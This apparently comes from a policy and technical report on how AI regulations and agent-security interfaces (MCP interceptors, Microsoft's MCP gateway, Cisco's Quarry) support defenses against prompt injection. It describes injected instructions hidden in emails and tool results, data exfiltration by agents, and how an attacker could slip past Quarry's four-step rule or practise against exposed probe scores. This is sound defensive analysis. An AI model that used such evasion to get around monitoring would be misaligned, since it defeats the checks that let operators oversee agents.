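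The US standards agency NIST published a voluntary profile for generative AI in 2024 with about 200 suggested actions. They include installing content filters, which can use fixed rules or machine learning, and attacking the system to find its weaknesses. A company that treats the profile as a checklist gets credit for having a filter, regardless of how well it works.

NIST's older catalog of security controls, which federal agencies have to use, includes one called "information flow enforcement". An optional addition to that control uses labels attached to data to decide where the data may go, which is essentially what FIDES does. An agency could therefore ask for such a defense without waiting for a new rule.

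The 2025 edition of OWASP's list of risks for language models gives seven measures against prompt injection, including filtering, limiting what the model can access, asking a person to approve risky actions, and marking which content came from outside. The advice is good, but a vendor that sells only a filter can still advertise that it "addresses" the list's top risk.

China has gone furthest in naming a mechanism. In February 2024, its cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document under which providers of public chatbots should check user input with keywords, classifiers or similar methods. The recommended keyword list has at least 10,000 entries. The document also sets a test in which the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones. Together, these thresholds make it harder to pass off a useless filter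 as a good one. But providers compile the questions themselves, and passing the test is little evidence that an agent would resist malicious instructions hidden in an email it reads.

| Rule or list | Status | What it names | Could a weak text filter earn credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Results, and attacks to guard against | Not much, unless a later standard names filters |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Filters, as one example among several | Only if nobody tests it |
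| NIST's generative AI profile | Voluntary | Filters, among about 200 actions | Yes, for that action |
| OWASP's list | Voluntary | Filters, as one of seven measures | Yes, if a buyer accepts one measure |
| China's 2024 document | Used in official safety assessments | Keywords and classifiers, plus refusal rates | Yes, if it passes a fixed set of questions |

Insurers could create a similar incentive. Many cyber insurers already ask whether a company has endpoint detection software, the successor to antivirus, and they could start asking about AI guardrails. One of the clearest changes so far is that, since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI losses from general liability policies. These exclusions give companies a reason to be careful but don't favor any particular defense.

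A rule that names only a result can be harder to follow and check than one that names a specific defense. Small companies may not know how to reach the result, and an auditor can check for a filter much faster than for "appropriate robustness". A reasonable compromise is to name a minimum defense, accept alternatives that do as well in a test, and change the test regularly. The tests would cost money, and somebody would have to keep inventing new attacks for them.

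### Why vendors want a shared interface

Every coding agent has its own hooks. Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture* lists 24 products that monitor agents. One of them, from CrowdStrike, uses the hooks of five agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenCode and Cursor. If all 24 products supported all five agents, their makers would have to write 24 × 5 = 120 connections. With a shared interface, each product and each agent would need only one, for a total of 29.

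Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter* gives this as the reason for the MCP interceptor proposal. The charter's working group wants to standardize how outside code can check or change a message. Its leads come from Bloomberg and Saxo Bank, which are more likely to buy guardrails than to sell them. But the charter excludes the internal hooks of programs such as Claude Code, so the proposal would replace only some of the 120 connections.

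### What an MCP interceptor receives

An interceptor is either a validator, which accepts or rejects a message, or a mutator, which changes it. It can run inside the application, beside it or on a remote server. WorkOS describes a tool call that would create a support ticket containing a customer's phone number. Before the client sends the message, a mutator replaces the number with a placeholder, and a validator then checks that the message is clean. On the receiving side, a validator checks the message before a mutator changes it.

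Each interceptor receives the event name, the message, and whether the message is a request or a response. A validator returns a yes or no, a severity and an explanation. A mutator returns the changed message. In the Go implementation of the proposal, a validator gets the message as raw JSON instead of a simplified text string.

Labels should therefore be able to get through. GitHub's server puts its labels in MCP's `_meta` field, which is part of the message, so a validator could read them and block private data from going to a public tool. A mutator could also add labels to data from a server that doesn't supply any. Mutators run last on incoming messages, so that message's validators would run before the labels were added. This is acceptable for information-flow control, which mainly needs the labels at the next tool call, but the client has to store them until then.

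A probe's score is harder to pass along. The working group wants interceptors to cover calls to the model as well as to tools. An interceptor could act on the score if the model's server included it in its reply and the client passed on the whole reply. But neither the charter nor the latest redesign mentions a field for it, so each vendor would have to invent one.

That redesign dates from April 2026, when Degiorgio's *Updated SEP* (2026) removed the proposal's detailed message formats and a third type of interceptor that only observed. Any interceptor can now run in an audit mode that records what it would have done, so a company can try out a check and then turn on blocking by changing one setting. Peder Holdgaard Pedersen, another of the group's leads, preferred the separate observer and thought it strange to have a validator that doesn't validate. Degiorgio replied that much of the industry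 already uses another standard, OpenTelemetry, for monitoring.

Early users also disagree about when to stop a dangerous tool. According to WorkOS, some want to remove the tool from the list the model receives, because an attacker can't get a model to call a tool that isn't on its list. Others prefer to block individual calls, since a tool may be safe with some arguments and dangerous with others. The second approach suits label-based defenses better, because sending an email may be fine until the agent reads a stranger's message, and by then the model already has its list of tools.

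### An early tool that tried to shape the standard

MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026) is unusually direct evidence of how early middleware affects a standard. MCP Hangar makes a program that sits beside an agent and intercepts its MCP traffic. In May 2026 its developers recorded a plan to follow the interceptor proposal and "influence spec toward our architecture", and noted that the working group was building what MCP Hangar already had.

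The proposal also influenced the project, whose developers reorganized their hooks to match it and added mutators, which their program had lacked. The project's plans show that vendors are trying to get their existing designs into the standard, but one project's plans can't show whose design will be adopted, or even whether its own architecture is a bad one.

The proposal has moved slowly. The original, SEP-1763, dates from November 2025, and a revised version replaced it in April 2026. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, which sets out the rules for optional additions to MCP, still listed interceptors as experimental. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) listed five priorities in August, none of them named for interceptors.

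Other interfaces are already in use. LangChain has interceptors for Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool calls, which can change a tool's name, arguments and network headers. MCP's *Extensions* explains how code written with the official Python toolkit can wrap a tool call. Gaikwad (2026) writes in *Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols* that no specification defines how proxies between agents and tools must behave. Gaikwad's proposal to fix this is an individual submission to the internet's standards body, so it has no official standing yet.

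### Microsoft's toolkit and its gateway

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a free set of controls for agents. It attaches to extension points that frameworks already have, such as LangChain's callbacks and the middleware in Microsoft's own Agent Framework, so it can be used before frameworks agree on a shared interface. This helps it spread quickly, but its checks receive only the information that each framework provides.

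The toolkit also has a gateway for MCP. In Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, the gateway checks each tool call in this order:

1. If the tool is on the list of forbidden tools, the gateway blocks the call.
2. If the company has a list of allowed tools and this one isn't on it, the gateway blocks the call.
3. If the tool is on the list of sensitive tools, the gateway asks for approval. If nobody has set up a way to approve calls, it blocks this one.
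4. If the agent has used up its quota of calls, the gateway blocks the call.
5. Otherwise the call goes ahead.

The check receives the agent's ID, the tool's name and the arguments, and returns yes or no with a reason. It has no field for a label, so if the email assistant tries to send a summary to an address, the check can't determine whether the user typed that address or it came from a stranger's email. A developer could work around this because the approval step runs the developer's own code, which could look up the agent's labels, or a probe's score, somewhere else.

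A second check scans what the tool returns for injected instructions, passwords, personal data and suspicious links. It can block the response, remove the dangerous parts or only log them.

The defaults are strict in some places and loose in others. The specification says that unknown agents start with no access to tools, but an empty list of allowed tools permits every tool. The scanner counts email addresses as personal data, and the default response to a detection is to block. Read literally, this would stop an email assistant from reading any message that shows the sender's address, so its developer would probably loosen the setting immediately.

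### Cisco's rules for sequences of actions

Cisco released Project Quarry on October 28, 2026, under the Apache license. *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks Hidden in Harmless* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as a rule language for attacks that emerge only over a series of harmless actions. Cisco says it already uses Quarry in its commercial product, AI Defense.

Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA* gives an example of a Quarry rule. An agent may read a password file and may send a request to an outside server, but Quarry raises an alert if the request comes within four steps of reading the file. To do this, Quarry needs the whole session, including messages, tool calls, their results and MCP traffic. It compiles each rule into a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves from one state to the next as events arrive. Rules can also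 call classifiers, for instance to find instructions hidden in an image.

The rule about passwords is a rough substitute for a confidentiality label. An attacker who knows the rule could have the agent take four harmless steps in between, so that the request comes on the fifth. A longer window would catch this but raise more false alarms. FIDES has no window, because its label stays on the conversation until the data leaves it. Quarry's advantage is that nobody has to label the data.

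Quarry's rules can combine classifiers with sequences of events, so they would probably work well with a probe's score or a label, but somebody would first have to write these into the session record. If Quarry becomes popular, the names its rules use for things in that record could last a long time, as ModSecurity's have. It would then be harder to add a defense that needs something the rules have no name for.

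| Interface | What a check receives | What it can return | Labels | Probe scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP interceptors | One message, as structured data | Accept, reject or change the message | Yes, in `_meta` | Possible, but no standard field |
| Microsoft's MCP gateway | Agent ID, tool name, and arguments or response | Allow, deny, clean or log | Only through a workaround | Only through a workaround |
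| Project Quarry | The record of a whole session | Alert or block | If the record contains them | If the record contains them |

### Leaving room for later defenses

The easiest precaution is to reserve a field for later use. MCP's `_meta` already does this, and WorkOS reports that the original interceptor proposal reserved space for a cryptographic signature, which could eventually prove that a check took place. But an old client may ignore a "private" label in such a field and publish the data. Reserved fields can also stop working if nobody uses them, a problem that GREASE addresses in TLS.

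MCP partly addresses the first danger. Clients and servers declare which extensions they support, and a server can reject a client that lacks one it requires. A payroll server, for example, could reject clients that don't support labels, but hardly any clients could use it at first.

Negotiation also makes testing harder. A server that supports three versions of the protocol and five optional extensions has 3 × 2⁵ = 96 possible combinations. Developers will test only a few of them, and an attacker may be able to push a connection into a less secure one. A policy for removing old features helps limit the number of combinations. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes the policy that MCP adopted with its July version.

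A more ambitious choice is to replace plain text with typed context, which labels each piece of text with its source and permitted readers. This would help FIDES most, but text filters could also use the labels to apply a stricter threshold to text from strangers.

Typed context takes more work to supply, and many applications don't have the information. If the format required it, some developers would avoid the interface or fill in the fields with guesses, and a wrong label may be worse than none because other software will rely on it. Allowing "unknown" as a value and having checks treat it as untrusted would be better, although this has the same drawback as treating unlabeled tools as untrusted in FIDES.

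### Strict defaults and tests

In the April redesign, interceptors fail closed by default. But MCP extensions are off unless a developer turns them on, so a company that does nothing gets no check. Turning checks on for everyone would protect more people but also break working applications, and MCP's maintainers would get the blame.

Conformance tests can show whether products work together. Before an MCP extension can become stable, it needs two independent implementations, one client and one server, that work together, and a test scenario that others can run. This favors ideas backed by large companies, because a university team with a new defense may have to persuade someone else to build the other implementation. The test also checks only whether the software follows the specification, so a filter that labels every attack "safe" in the correct format would pass.

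Stability can also delay security improvements. Changes to a stable extension take effect only with a new version of MCP. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) describes plans for two new versions a year, so an improvement that just misses one could wait about six months. Experimental extensions can change at any time, which is better for research but makes companies reluctant to depend on them.

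### What a foundation can protect

In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the Agentic AI Foundation, whose board handles matters such as the budget and membership. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 people have contributed to the protocol, but that its small group of core maintainers still makes the final decisions about what goes into it.

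A foundation makes it harder for one company to close a protocol or change its license. It can also maintain a project when a company loses interest, as OWASP did with ModSecurity. But it doesn't guarantee quick or good decisions. OpenSSL's users waited six years for the QUIC functions even though no single vendor owned the project. Companies that fund a foundation may also agree with one another more readily than with a small competitor whose defense would make their products obsolete.

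### The case for choosing early

While the working group waits for the perfect interface, companies go without checks they could have had, and vendors write more private connections, each of which gives somebody a reason to resist the eventual standard. If an interface supports most of the useful defenses today and its designers can extend it later, committing to it now may protect more people than adopting a better one three years from now.

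The strongest objection to choosing early is that designers can't know what later defenses will need. OpenSSL took more than 25 years to remove its ENGINE interface. But designers can leave much of an interface open. The interceptor proposal is a fairly safe early choice for tool calls because it passes on the whole message and doesn't prescribe how to check it. Microsoft's gateway, as drafted, would be riskier because its basic check has no field for the source of an argument. Adding an optional context field would be easy now, but once hundreds of companies have written their own checks, each would have to be persuaded to use it.

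For probes, the most useful early step would be to agree on how a model server reports a score. Each score would need to come with the probe's name and version, the risk it measures and the text it covers, because 0.8 from one probe may mean something different from 0.8 from another. Vendors of closed models might still refuse to share detailed scores, because attackers could use them to practice evading the probe, but reporting only "flagged" or "not flagged" would reveal less.
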